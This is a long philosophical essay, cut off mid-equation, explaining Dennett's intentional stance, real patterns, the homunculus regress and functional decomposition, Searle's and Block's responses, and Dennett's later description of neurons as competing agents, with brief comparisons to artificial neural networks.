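# Dennett's intentional stance and whether functional decomposition ends in mechanism

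## What is the intentional stance, and why does taking a mind apart threaten a regress?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the strategy and defended it for some fifty years. He paired it with a programme for explaining a mind by dividing it into parts that do simpler jobs, then dividing those parts again until a machine can do the jobs that remain. For most of his career, Dennett counted neurons among the simple parts at the bottom. From 2008 he argued that they are better seen as small agents with needs of their own, which makes it less clear that the dividing ever reaches a bottom. The same doubt now arises about artificial neural networks, which people readily describe as believing and wanting things and which researchers are trying to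 take apart.

Philosophers call a mental state "intentional" when it is about something, as the belief that the bank is shut is about the bank. The word does not mean "on purpose" here.

### One chess computer, three ways to predict it

Dennett's standard example comes from *Intentional Systems* (1971). A person is playing chess against a computer and wants to know its next move.

One method, the *physical stance*, is to predict the machine's behavior from its physical state and the laws of physics. In principle, the player could follow the incoming energy through every circuit until the computer prints its reply. Only the physical stance lets the player predict a breakdown. But the calculation would be impractically long, so people reserve this stance for simple problems, such as an unplugged computer.

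A player who knows the program can instead take the *design stance* and predict the machine's behavior from what its parts are for, assuming they work as they should. The parts may be large, such as a component that generates strategies, or as small as a transistor. The player can ignore what the parts are made of, which makes prediction far less work, but the prediction goes wrong as soon as a part fails. Dennett also thought that the best chess programs of 1971 had already become too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance.

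The third option, the *intentional stance*, is to treat the computer rather like a human opponent. The player assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, then asks which move would be most rational given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and the machine's information about the board. This takes almost no effort, but it fails more easily than the other two stances. It fails if the program has a flaw, if the position has no single best move, or if the player is too weak to find the best move. The last case is now normal, since no human plays as well as the strongest chess programs.

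These stances are compatible. The same person can play against the computer in the morning and repair it in the afternoon, changing stance to suit the task.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the intentional strategy as a procedure for predicting behavior. An observer first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule of thumb, these are all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The observer next works out which desires it ought to have, starting in the human case with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Finally, the observer predicts that the agent will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true.

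Anyone can predict, without having studied mice, that a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go to the cheese. The predictor works out what the mouse ought to believe about the cat, given what a sensible mouse in its position would believe, and assigns it that belief without looking inside it. False beliefs and self-destructive desires do occur, but each needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool still believes, correctly, that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The predictor likewise starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the evidence comes in.

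Predictions from the intentional stance are often coarse. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have some merit, so the stance narrows the options without identifying the move a player will make. But coarse predictions can be chained together. Dennett observed that if a US secretary of state announced he was a paid Soviet agent, anybody could foresee the cabinet meeting, the suspension, the news conference, the editorials and the letters to the editors, a sequence that no imaginable extension of physics or biology could predict.

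### Why predictive success is supposed to be enough

Dennett calls something an *intentional system* if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. His 1971 definition did not say that such systems really have beliefs, only that an observer can predict them by ascribing beliefs. Calling these "belief-analogues" instead would make no difference to the predictions. Ten years later, *True Believers* went further, holding that any system the strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, believing that it is raining is nothing more than being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

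The obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it would count everything as having beliefs and desires. Dennett illustrated this with the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett replied that the strategy gives us no new prediction in this case, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the belief and desire to fit.

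A thermostat is harder to dismiss. It turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room has reached the temperature it "wants", and a person with no grasp of the mechanism can use that description to predict its behavior correctly every time. An engineer who understands the switch can make the same predictions without it. An intentional description is *available* if somebody can apply it at all, and *needed* if dropping it loses predictions that no workable lower-level description supplies. It is available but not needed for the lectern and the thermostat, and needed for the mouse, the chess computer and the secretary of state.

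*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a test for the difference, called the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and no single chemical explanation covers all of those episodes and no others. In each of them, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. An ordinary thermostat works its switch by the same mechanism every time, so the mechanical explanation already covers exactly the right cases, and saying that the thermostat wants something adds nothing.

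Whether the intentional stance is needed depends on who is making the predictions. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection with Dennett by imagining Martians who understand us as well as clever engineers understand thermostats. They can predict every human movement from physics alone, so they don't need to attribute beliefs to us. If being a believer depends on an observer's needs, then belief is subjective, and we are not believers from the Martians' point of view.

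Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can compute the exact motions of the broker's fingers and vocal cords, but they don't see that countless other motions, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. He also imagined a human and a Martian competing to predict what happens after a telephone call. A woman answers the telephone and says that her husband should pick up some wine on the way home, since he is bringing the boss to dinner. The human predicts at once that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after calculating, among many other things, how the car brakes at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. A member of the audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could also compute the human's prediction,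 as one more physical event. Dennett agreed, but answered that the Martian would still have no idea how a creature so cut off from the relevant facts had produced a true sentence about them.

The reply rebuts the claim that belief exists only for observers with limited brains. It does not draw a sharp line between people and thermostats, and Dennett did not want one. He asked his readers to imagine improving a thermostat one step at a time. A simple thermostat could just as easily control the water level in a tank, so its inner state is hardly about heat. If it could also see occupants shivering, use some knowledge of geography, and buy its own fuel, its inner organisation would suit fewer and fewer other jobs. Eventually it would make sense to say that it has beliefs about this particular room, though belief would not suddenly appear at any one step.

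### What makes a pattern real

The Martians miss a pattern, but an observer can also imagine patterns that are not there. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used the mathematics of compression to distinguish real patterns from imagined ones. He printed six frames of 900 black and white dots, all generated by the same rule (ten black, ten white, and so on along each row) with varying amounts of random error. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a frame follows the rule closely, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

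Information theory lets us calculate how the saving shrinks. If each dot breaks the rule with probability *p*, describing the exceptions takes on average at least about 900 × H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). With one dot in a hundred wrong, that is about 73 bits, plus a few more to state the rule. With one in four wrong, it is about 730, still fewer than 900. With half of them wrong, it is the full 900, so the rule saves nothing and no pattern remains.

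Dennett used the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, to connect simple physical systems to minds. The game is a grid of cells, each on or off, and one rule governs every step. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and any other cell is off. From the physical stance, an observer can predict every step perfectly. Certain shapes, called gliders, travel across the grid and keep their form, while others, called eaters, consume them. An observer can also predict a good deal by speaking of gliders and eaters, though stray debris can make those predictions wrong.

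In principle, one can build a universal computer out of such pieces, on a grid of around ten trillion cells, and have it play chess against itself. An observer who realises what the array is doing can then ask what White's best move is instead of computing trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The example is strong because it contains no hidden ingredient. The complete physics fits in a few lines, and an observer can still find the shorter description in terms of moves and aims.

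The observer of the grid must first decide which clumps of cells count as which chess moves, and with a sufficiently contrived scheme, one could find chess in almost anything. Millhouse (2021), a philosophical paper on Dennett's criterion, proposes a direct measure, on which a system contains a pattern to the extent that a short program can carry out the interpretation faithfully. This gives a firmer reason than Dennett did to exclude the lectern, and it requires a stronger commitment to the patterns being real.

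Dennett refused to classify his view as either realism about beliefs or instrumentalism, on which beliefs are only useful fictions. He wouldn't side with Jerry Fodor, for whom beliefs are structures in the brain written in an inner language, or with Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to do away with beliefs. In Dennett's view, both went beyond the evidence. The patterns are objective, since people who bet on them win, and someone who calls beliefs fictions cannot explain that success. But two observers could interpret the same woman in different ways, each reliable over the years but wrong on different occasions, and still disagree about a momentous choice she is about to make. No deeper fact would show which observer had identified her real beliefs, which a realist of Fodor's sort cannot accept.

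Felipe De Brigard, a former student of Dennett's, recalls in *Remembering Dan* that Dennett was irritated when people reduced a view to an "ism". In 1991 Dennett argued only that his account of belief could well be right, because a parallel account is plainly right for dots and gliders. A critic may accept that every pattern is real and still hold that believing involves something more.

### People and their parts

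So far the beliefs have belonged to whole systems, but scientists also speak of parts in this way. We say that a person recognises a painting, and neuroscientists say that the fusiform gyrus, a region of the brain, recognises faces. Drayson (2024) explains in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction* that the first statement is at the *personal level* and the second at the *subpersonal level*, terms that go back to Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969).

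Dennett introduced the distinction between the personal and the sub-personal with the case of pain. Once we have said that a woman is in pain, that she knows where it hurts, and that this made her pull her hand away, we have said all that the vocabulary for persons allows. If we go on to talk about nerves and brain events, he wrote, we have abandoned the subject of pain. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, takes this to be a point about two kinds of explanation. On this reading, physicists can explain a gas's behaviour over again by describing its molecules, but nobody can explain over again, by describing neurons, why it made sense for the woman to move her hand. Hornsby thinks that Dennett was right in 1969 and abandoned the position during the 1970s. Drayson distinguishes wholes from parts, so the same psychological words can apply to both.

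According to *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026), a conference abstract that rereads Dennett's 1969 book, the text supports both readings. Dennett keeps the personal and subpersonal levels apart when he discusses pain but connects them when he discusses reasons. He holds that something is my real reason for acting because an event with that content is among the brain events that cause the act. He also replaces the everyday word "aware" with two technical terms, which still apply to persons but have subpersonal criteria.

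If Hornsby is right, no account of a person's parts will explain why that person did anything. Explaining a mind by its parts requires the other reading, to which Dennett committed himself. Critics accused him and the neuroscientists of a plain fallacy, since what is true of a whole person need not be true of a part. Dennett replied, in a 2007 passage that Drayson quotes, that it is a surprising empirical fact that parts of our brains do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions".

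### The viewer inside the viewer

A *homunculus*, Latin for "little man", is a part of a mind described as if it were an agent doing a job. The problem with homunculi is clearest in the case of vision. Suppose that a person sees a tree because the eyes send a picture of it to the brain. A picture does not see anything, so somebody still has to look at it. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, gives the example of a camera obscura, a dark room with a pinhole in one wall and a full-colour image of the street on the opposite wall. All the information is on the wall, but the room sees nothing.

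So the theory adds an inner viewer, whose own seeing then needs explaining. If the viewer sees by having a picture inside it, a second viewer is needed to look at that picture, a third inside the second, and so on without end. If the viewer sees in some other way, the theory still lacks the explanation of seeing that it was meant to provide.

Vision is the most vivid case, but Dennett pointed out in 1971 that the same thing happens whenever a theorist calls some event in the brain a signal, a message or a command. A message needs someone to understand it, so the theorist has taken out what Dennett called "a loan of intelligence". The theorist must then find whatever reads the message and explain how it does so without assuming further intelligence. Until then, the theory assumes the intelligence it was meant to explain.

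The psychologist B. F. Skinner refused to assume intelligence when explaining behaviour. He tried to state laws that linked physical stimuli to bodily movements, with no mention of what the animal wants or thinks. Dennett replied with the example of a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If the law concerned bodily movements, then after the bar was moved an inch further away, the mouse would still take four steps and jab at empty air. Anyone who knows mice expects a fifth step, because the mouse is after the food. On this account, Skinner's predictions succeeded because his boxes left the animal only one movement that made sense. Dennett therefore recommended assuming intelligence freely and explaining it later. The test of the whole programme became whether a theorist can *discharge* a homunculus, that is, replace it with a mechanism that needs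 no intelligence.

### A system that nobody designed part by part

The programmers who wrote the chess computer of 1971 had already explained some of its intelligence in simpler terms. They began with a problem in intentional terms (how to get the machine to consider the right information) and ended with a design whose parts they had chosen. An artificial neural network is designed only in part. It consists of many simple *units*, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights usually start out random. In *training*, a procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output for an example and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A *language model* is a large network trained in this way to predict the next piece of a text. Engineers decide how to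 connect the units, which examples to use and what counts as an error, but nobody writes the functions that the trained weights carry out, and nobody could do so for a network with billions of weights.

This leaves an odd gap among the stances. Anyone with a copy of the weights can repeat the network's arithmetic exactly, and people who talk to a language model can often guess what it will do by treating it as something with information and goals. But the network doesn't come with the intermediate description, which would explain what its parts are for.

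Two questions about that missing description apply to both brains and networks, and they are easy to confuse. The first is whether explaining a system by parts with simpler jobs, and those parts by simpler parts still, eventually reaches parts that work without any intelligence. The second is whether the functions we assign by reasoning down from the system's behaviour correspond to anything we find by studying its components.

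Whether a mind is mechanical all the way through and whether its parts correspond to the beliefs we ascribe to it are separate questions. A brain may be entirely mechanical and yet contain nothing that corresponds to its owner's beliefs. Dennett insisted on this in 1981. He called it beyond doubt that behaviour has a real pattern, but an open empirical question whether a similar pattern inside the head produces it. Intentional prediction cannot answer that question, because it assumes nothing about the inside of the head and works equally well whatever is there. As De Brigard notes in explaining Dennett's position, two people could share the same beliefs while running entirely different inner programs. It is also conceivable that the functions we ascribe correspond neatly to inner parts at every level we examine, but that each new set of parts turns out to be agents again.

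## How can a mind be broken down until a machine can do the work?

Dennett took his method for discharging homunculi from computer programmers. Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, an essay collection first published in 1978, describes how a programmer might get a computer to understand questions in English. The programmer breaks this problem into smaller ones, such as recognising that a sentence is a question, telling its subject from its predicate, and ignoring irrelevant ways of parsing it. The first design is a flow chart of homunculi, such as evaluators, rememberers, discriminators and overseers, whose jobs seem to need a person. The programmer then divides each homunculus into smaller and less clever ones. Eventually a homunculus needs only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers when told to, and a machine can replace it.

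The passage comes from a 1975 essay, "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away". The law of effect is the behaviourist principle that animals repeat actions that bring them rewards. Behaviourists tried to build upwards from mechanical principles like this one until it made sense to speak of beliefs and aims. Dennett thought programmers were working on the same task in the opposite direction, starting with beliefs and aims and working down to mechanism.

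In 1969 Dennett had scorned theories that replaced the little man in the brain, or homunculus, with a committee. He later called his scorn a big mistake, because dividing the work among a committee lets a theorist explain intelligence that the theory had assumed. Each member does less than the whole did, and so leaves less to explain. Writing the theory as a program tests whether this has succeeded. A human critic may overlook a step that assumes intelligence, but a computer cannot carry out such a step, so a program that runs has no homunculi left in it. Dennett held that a working program shows, at a minimum, that some mechanism can have the capacity in question. Showing that a brain does the job in the same way takes further argument.

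Dennett chose invention, which looks hard to divide, as a test. Many programs of the time split the work between a generator, which produces candidate solutions, and a tester, which accepts or rejects them by stored criteria. Neither part is an inventor, since the generator can work without judging its candidates and the tester needs no originality to apply its criteria. Dennett also gave an argument, which he admitted was sketchy, that all genuine learning works this way at some level. If a programmer supplies the new design, or the old design already guaranteed it, the system has not learned anything. Otherwise something arbitrary has entered the process, and the result will beat chance only if the system can reject bad candidates using information it already has.

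The philosopher William Lycan named the view *homuncular functionalism*. Dennett accepted the name, but he was a homuncular functionalist only about the features of people that a mature psychology would keep. He imagined a society whose members speak of having "fatigues" in their legs or their spirit, and who wonder where a fatigue is located and whether the same one can go away and come back. These people really do get tired, but physiologists shouldn't look for fatigues. Dennett thought that beliefs and pains, as people ordinarily conceive of them, had the same status as fatigues.

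### Three conditions and a finite descent

The psychologist Fred Attneave had already defended homunculi in 1961. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, quotes his argument that the regress starts only when a theorist leaves every job to the homunculus. Attneave suggested that homunculi could even be nested, provided that each had an outer layer of functions that the next one in lacked. If the outermost homunculus has ten functions and each step inwards removes at least one, there can be at most ten homunculi.

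In 1968, Jerry Fodor described a little man in the head who ties your shoes by following a rulebook. Fodor used the little man as a placeholder, a "representative pro tem" for a set of instructions that refers to no unanalysed psychological process. Robert Cummins gave the method a general form in 1975 and called it functional analysis. On his account, we explain a capacity of a whole by the simpler capacities of its parts and by how those parts are organised, and we can do this for an assembly line as well as for a mind. As the parts become simpler, more of the explanation depends on their organisation. Dennett cited both Attneave and Fodor in "Artificial Intelligence as Philosophy and as Psychology" (1978).

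In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor identifies three conditions for a good decomposition in this literature, though she later rejects them. The capacities of the parts must differ from the capacity they explain. They must also be simpler; in Lycan's words, the team's members must be "more specialized and less talented" than the whole. And the division must continue until none of the remaining capacities is cognitive.

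The first condition rules out explanations like the one Molière mocked, that a potion puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". But an inner agent with all of our abilities would still explain something. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, points out that if surgeons found a little man in someone's head looking at the retinal images, that would explain how the person came to see a particular page, but not what seeing is, since we would have to ask the same question about the little man.

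The second condition does not by itself guarantee that the descent ends, because a quantity can shrink at every step and never reach zero, as when we keep halving it. Attneave's version does end, because it removes whole functions from a finite stock. Dennett's version ends because the third condition requires it to, so a theorist who has not reached parts without intelligence has not finished. A programmer can show that the work is finished, since a program contains finitely many instructions and the computer's circuits carry out each one. The claim that the work could also be finished for a brain was a bet on future research.

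Nizami thinks that Attneave and Dennett both failed. He argues that nested controllers must all have the same responsibilities, so the series never gets simpler. But Attneave dropped that assumption. Nizami adds that neurons do not sit inside other neurons. This is true, and it would matter if the homunculi were physically packed inside one another, but Dennett divided up a job, and the parts that share a job don't have to contain one another.

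Dennett argued that accepting all three conditions leaves very little room for a psychology whose simplest parts are neither intelligent nor mechanical. He relied on Church's thesis, the widely accepted but unprovable claim that a very simple computer can perform any mathematical task for which there is a clear recipe of simple steps. If the smallest parts of a psychological theory need no intelligence, their tasks are ones that "any fool can do", and by Church's thesis a machine can do them too. A theory that cannot be mechanised would therefore still contain an undischarged homunculus. Dennett acknowledged that this argument assumes both Church's thesis and the possibility of a complete and adequate psychology. A critic of the whole programme is more likely to deny the second assumption.

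### Picking the larger of two numbers

Dennett stopped his description at the homunculus that picks the larger of two numbers, but we can also describe the wiring that does this. Suppose the program has found two ways to read an ambiguous question. It has scored reading A at 2 and reading B at 1, and it must keep the reading with the higher score.

In binary notation, two digits are enough to write any number from 0 to 3. The left digit counts twos and the right digit counts ones, so 2 is 10 and 1 is 01. Call the digits of the first number A1 and A0, and those of the second B1 and B0. If A1 is 1 and B1 is 0, A is larger whatever the other digits are. If A1 and B1 are equal, A is larger only when A0 is 1 and B0 is 0. So A is larger than B exactly when the following expression comes out as 1:

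(A1 AND NOT B1) OR ((A1 = B1) AND (A0 AND NOT B0))

A *logic gate* is a component that gives a fixed output for each combination of inputs. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Another gate gives 1 if its two inputs are the same. For the scores 2 and 1, the gates do the following:

| Operation | Inputs | Output |
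|---|---|---|
| A1 AND NOT B1 | 1, and 0 turned into 1 | 1 |
| A1 = B1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| A0 AND NOT B0 | 0, and 1 turned into 0 | 0 |
| Second output AND third output | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| First output OR fourth output | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The final result, G, is 1, which means that A is larger. A few more gates then pass on the larger score by computing (G AND the digit of A) OR (NOT G AND the digit of B) for each digit. Since G is 1, the part of the formula containing B's digit is always 0, and the circuit passes on A, which is binary 10, or 2. If B had been larger, G would have been 0 and the circuit would have passed on B instead.

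Saying that the whole circuit "picks" the larger number is still a convenient way to predict its output. But we don't need this intentional description, because there are only sixteen possible pairs of inputs and a table with sixteen rows gives all the same predictions. One level down, the word "picks" doesn't apply to any of the gates. The gate that combines A1 with NOT B1 would give the same output if its inputs came from a pair of light switches, so it isn't comparing two numbers. Yet the gates together account for everything the circuit does when it picks a number.

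We can still ask how an AND gate works. In one electrical version, two input switches sit on the same circuit, so current flows only when both are closed, and an electromagnet then closes a third switch. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, also describes a version in which a leashed cat strains hard enough to open a mouse's cage only if it can see two other mice. These devices work by different physical means but do the same job in a computation. Psychological explanation stops at what Block calls *primitive processors*, components whose function psychologists have to describe but whose workings they can leave to another science, such as electronics.

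A primitive processor need not be physically simple. An adding machine could use an entire computer, or even a person, as each gate. The design would be wasteful, but the machine would still add, and its real primitives would lie inside those computers. Early homuncular functionalism treated neurons as the point where decomposition stops, a view Dennett began to revise in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008).

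### Why start from the top, and why programs may differ

The two-bit circuit was easy to understand because we knew its job before we looked at the gates. It would be harder to understand without knowing what the gates were for, and a brain has vastly more parts. Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, quote Dennett's reasons for working from the top down. A bottom-up psychology picks a basic unit and builds larger structures out of it. Dennett thought the two best-developed attempts had stalled. Behaviourists had chosen links between stimulus and response, which turned out to be the wrong kind of unit. Neurons and their signals might be good units, but there were too many of them, and their interactions became too complex to follow once researchers moved inwards from the nerves that carry signals to and from the brain. The objection to behaviourism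 is one of principle, while the objection to starting from neurons depends on what scientists could measure and compute in 1978.

Dennett's top-down method also differs from the functionalism that Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s. Putnam suggested that a mental state is a state of a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose behaviour is completely determined by a table of rules. On this machine-table view, two creatures that both believe snow is white must have the same table and be in the same state, whatever they are made of. Dennett thought this requirement was too strong, because people differ in their genes and upbringing. He saw no more reason to expect two people to have the same program than to expect their brains to match chemically.

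We could build a second device that finds the larger of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting 1 from both until one reaches 0. It would give the same answers as our circuit by a different procedure, and no state of one would correspond neatly to a state of the other. Dennett held that believers can differ in the same way. He took believing to be a matter of being predictable from the intentional stance, so two people can share the belief that snow is white even if their programs have nothing in common under any description.

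This lets Dennett avoid an implausible claim about our brains, but it also means that knowing what somebody believes does not tell us which decomposition is right. A programmer can use any design that works, but a psychologist trying to find the design people actually have needs evidence beyond the behaviour that design is supposed to explain.

### Who reads the zeros and ones?

John Searle, a philosopher known for arguing that running a program is never enough for understanding, thought that breaking a mind down into simpler and simpler homunculi rested on a mistake. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) used the example of a computer that multiplies six by eight. The top homunculus can multiply, the one below it can only add, and the ones below that can only convert numbers to binary or operate on binary symbols. At the bottom is a crowd of homunculi who can only say "Zero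 one, zero one". Searle objected that the machine itself contains only voltages, and a voltage counts as a 1 only because someone treats it as a 1. He concluded that the theory still needs a homunculus outside the machine to interpret the voltages.

A computer has a user who interprets its symbols, but Searle objected that the brain has no such user. We can describe a nail as computing how far to go into a board, given the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, but nobody thinks this explains hammering. He also argued that if computation only means assigning symbols to physical states, then everything computes. By that standard, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in it matched the program's structure.

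Our circuit shows that Searle was partly right. Engineers can let the higher voltage stand for 1 and the lower for 0, or the reverse. If we switch conventions for every input and output of the circuit that picks the larger number, whatever we used to read as *n* we now read as 3 − *n*, so 2 becomes 1 and 3 becomes 0. The same circuit, with the same currents, now picks the *smaller* number, and nothing in the wiring makes one description correct and the other wrong.

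But this does not mean that we can describe the circuit however we like. Block replied to the wall example that a computer must also be able to give the right outputs for inputs other than the ones it actually receives. With enough ingenuity, we could find states of a wall that correspond to comparing 2 with 1. To count as our circuit, the wall would also have to give the right result for the other fifteen pairs of inputs, and we have no reason to think that it would. Block concluded that what a device computes depends partly on us and partly on the device. Searle had already granted that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but he thought this did not affect his main point, since symbols would still exist only for an observer.

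Even if we grant Searle that point, his outside reader has a different job from the homunculi that Dennett wanted to discharge. Those homunculi did the work, and removing them without putting a mechanism in their place would have stopped the program. Searle's reader gives the voltages a meaning but does nothing to produce them, and so puts no intelligence back into the circuit. If everyone left the room, the machine would still keep one reading of the question and drop the other. It would keep the same reading under either convention, because reversing the convention also reverses the scores, and the smaller number would then mark the better reading. Searle himself wrote that arguments from repeated decomposition were "addressed to a different question".

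His objection is much stronger as a point about meaning, and here Block largely agrees with him. Block argues that functional analysis explains intelligence but not intentionality. A multiplier may consist of parts that only add and subtract, so none of them multiplies. But the adder's states are about numbers, just as the multiplier's are. The subject changes from numbers to digits only at the level of the gates, and no step in the analysis explains what it is for a state to be about a number.

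Breaking a mind into simpler parts does not explain how a physical state gets its content, but Dennett had a separate account of this. He held that a state has content because of the role it normally plays in a well-designed system. Searle would call that role another thing that an observer assigns, but he also held that hearts really do pump blood, whether or not anyone describes them that way. If a brain state can have a function in the same sense, no observer has to assign it, and Dennett can do without the interpreter as well.

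## Why did Dennett come to describe neurons as agents?

Dennett had pictured neurons as the simple parts at which functional decomposition ends. He revised that picture in a short 2008 essay, a recorded conversation in 2013, and chapter 8 of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). All three describe neurons as small agents, but they differ on what a machine can replace.

### "Committee" and "machine"

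In *Competition in the brain*, his answer to the website Edge's question for 2008, Dennett (2008) still thought that the method of *Brainstorms* was "basically right", but he regretted two of the words he had used to describe it. One of them, "committee", suggested an orderly bureaucracy in which each member has a fixed job and reports to another. Traditional AI programs did work like that, but Dennett now thought this kind of efficiency was very unbiological.

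Dennett's regret about the word "machine" was narrower. He still insisted that a machine could replace an individual neuron, and he called neurons "bio-machines". But he thought that neurons differ from the components of a computer, and that he had "stopped the finite regress of homunculi at least one step too early". In Big Think's interview *When Daniel Dennett Changes His Mind*, he says that a neuron is ultimately a machine but also an agent, which extends and retracts its branches and has its own reward systems.

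### Why a computer part has nothing to compete for

Dennett's argument starts from how engineers supply a computer's parts with power and processor time. The power supply runs every circuit, whether or not its results are used. Programs share the processor's time, and some systems let them bid for it, but a program that loses a bid only waits its turn. Whether a part gets what it needs therefore hardly depends on how well it performs. Dennett suspected that people vaguely sense this when they feel that a computer could never care about anything. He thought a computer doesn't have to care because nothing inside it is at risk, and that silicon itself might be as suitable for caring as organic molecules.

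Dennett thought that most cells in the body live in much the same way, like the sterile workers in an ant colony, but that brain cells "must compete vigorously in a marketplace". A neuron could "want" the energy and raw materials it needs to thrive, as its single-celled ancestors did. Neurons that connect more effectively and contribute more to the brain's large-scale activity get these resources. Dennett also described dopamine, serotonin and oxytocin, chemicals that change how neurons respond, as currencies that neurons try to take in as much as possible and use to "buy" influence in their networks.

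Functional decomposition explains what a neuron does as we might explain what a clerk does, by describing its job. If neurons compete, then what a neuron contributes to a person's thinking is only part of the reason it behaves as it does. The brain's computations would depend partly on which neurons had won the competition.

Dennett limited what he meant by calling neurons agents. He wrote that they are not conscious in any rich sense, since otherwise athlete's foot would be conscious too. He also considered them more cooperative than cancer cells, because they compete to stay active and influential but do not try to multiply. He still held that the intelligent control of an animal's behaviour is a computational process.

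The essay does not explain how the things a neuron supposedly wants, namely energy, dopamine and influence over other cells, are connected. Energy keeps a cell alive, but dopamine is not a source of energy, and influence is not obviously a form of either. Blood flow does increase in parts of the brain that become more active, but a supply that rises with demand is not enough to make a market, since a computer's power supply also delivers more power when the processor works harder.

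### Unemployed neurons and motiveless automata

Five years later, in *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, Dennett still argued that the brain is a computer, though one very unlike a desktop or laptop. He now had a further argument, based on the brain's ability to reorganise itself. *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, an online discussion of the conversation, quotes the passage. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich had sutured two of a monkey's fingers together, so that it no longer needed to represent them separately. The areas of cortex representing them soon shrank, freeing some cortex for other uses, and returned to roughly their earlier size after the sutures came out. Dennett also described experiments by Alvaro Pascual-Leone in which people wore blindfolds for weeks and their visual cortex began to adapt to touch and Braille.

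To explain why neurons are so eager to take on new work, Dennett advised treating them as "micro-agents" and asking what they gain from it. A neuron without work stops receiving neuromodulators, the chemicals he had called currencies in 2008. It then loses its receptors for them, which makes it even harder to find work, and finally it dies. In the earlier essay, Dennett had described a struggle for life in general terms, and he now had an actual sequence of events by which a neuron could lose that struggle.

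In the same conversation, Dennett suggested, as the wildest of speculations, that a genetic switch might have reactivated some of the selfish behaviour of neurons' free-living ancestors. Conscious Entities, a blog about the philosophy of mind, raised three objections. Neurons live and grow as cells, but their job is to pass on signals, and a cell that went "feral" would grow out of control and give the animal cancer. Neurons also rely heavily on the surrounding glial cells, so they could not become independent. And they probably evolved from cells that had already specialised in detecting chemicals for a larger organism, which would make them "domesticated twice over". The reviewer Marek Kohn found the idea of feral neurons thrilling but its value hard to specify.

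The blog's first objection also applies to Dennett's more cautious claims. Everyone agrees that neurons need energy to survive. To explain thinking by competition, Dennett has to show that how a neuron signals affects how much energy it gets, and that this energy supply affects how it signals.

By 2017, Dennett had moved the bottom of the decomposition from the neuron to the parts inside it. Gessell and De Brigard quote the passage from his book, which repeats the regret over "committee" and "machine" almost word for word. The 2008 essay describes the neuron as what a machine can replace, but the book uses that phrase for elements with rigid, routine tasks, with examples from inside the neuron. Motor proteins, which haul cargo around the cell, and microtubules, the tracks they run along, "really are motiveless automata". Neurons themselves play "more enterprising and idiosyncratic roles than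 the obedient clerks" he had once imagined. He told Big Think, more briefly, that we are robots made of robots made of robots.

I don't think the two texts contradict each other, because "a machine can replace it" can mean two things.

Saying that a neuron can be "replaced by a machine" can mean that some physical device could do everything the neuron does, which Dennett asserted in 2008 and never withdrew. It can also mean that the neuron's job is too simple to require intelligence, which is what he meant by the phrase in *Brainstorms*. By 2017, he thought this was true of motor proteins but not of neurons. Gessell and De Brigard add that since at least 2003 he had defended a "minimalist functionalism", the view that other materials could do a neuron's work in principle but probably not in practice.

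Dennett otherwise kept his earlier view. He told Tufts Now (2020) that there is no "boss neuron" and no traffic cop in the head. At the time, he was working with the biologist Michael Levin on how to theorise about such leaderless collectives.

### Seung, Fitch and Deacon

The phrase "selfish neurons" comes from the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, whose best-known proposal of this kind concerns synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. When a signal arrives, a synapse sometimes releases its chemical messenger and sometimes fails to. In *Learning in Spiking Neural Networks by Reinforcement of Stochastic Synaptic Transmission* (2003), Seung suggested that the brain uses this randomness to learn, much as evolution uses mutation. His synapses are "hedonistic" in that they become more likely to repeat whatever preceded a reward, whether that was a release or a failure.

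A simplified version of the rule fits on one line. Suppose that a synapse releases with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*q*)), where *q* is a number the synapse can adjust. After each incoming signal, *q* changes by

Δ*q* = η × *R* × (*r* − *p*)

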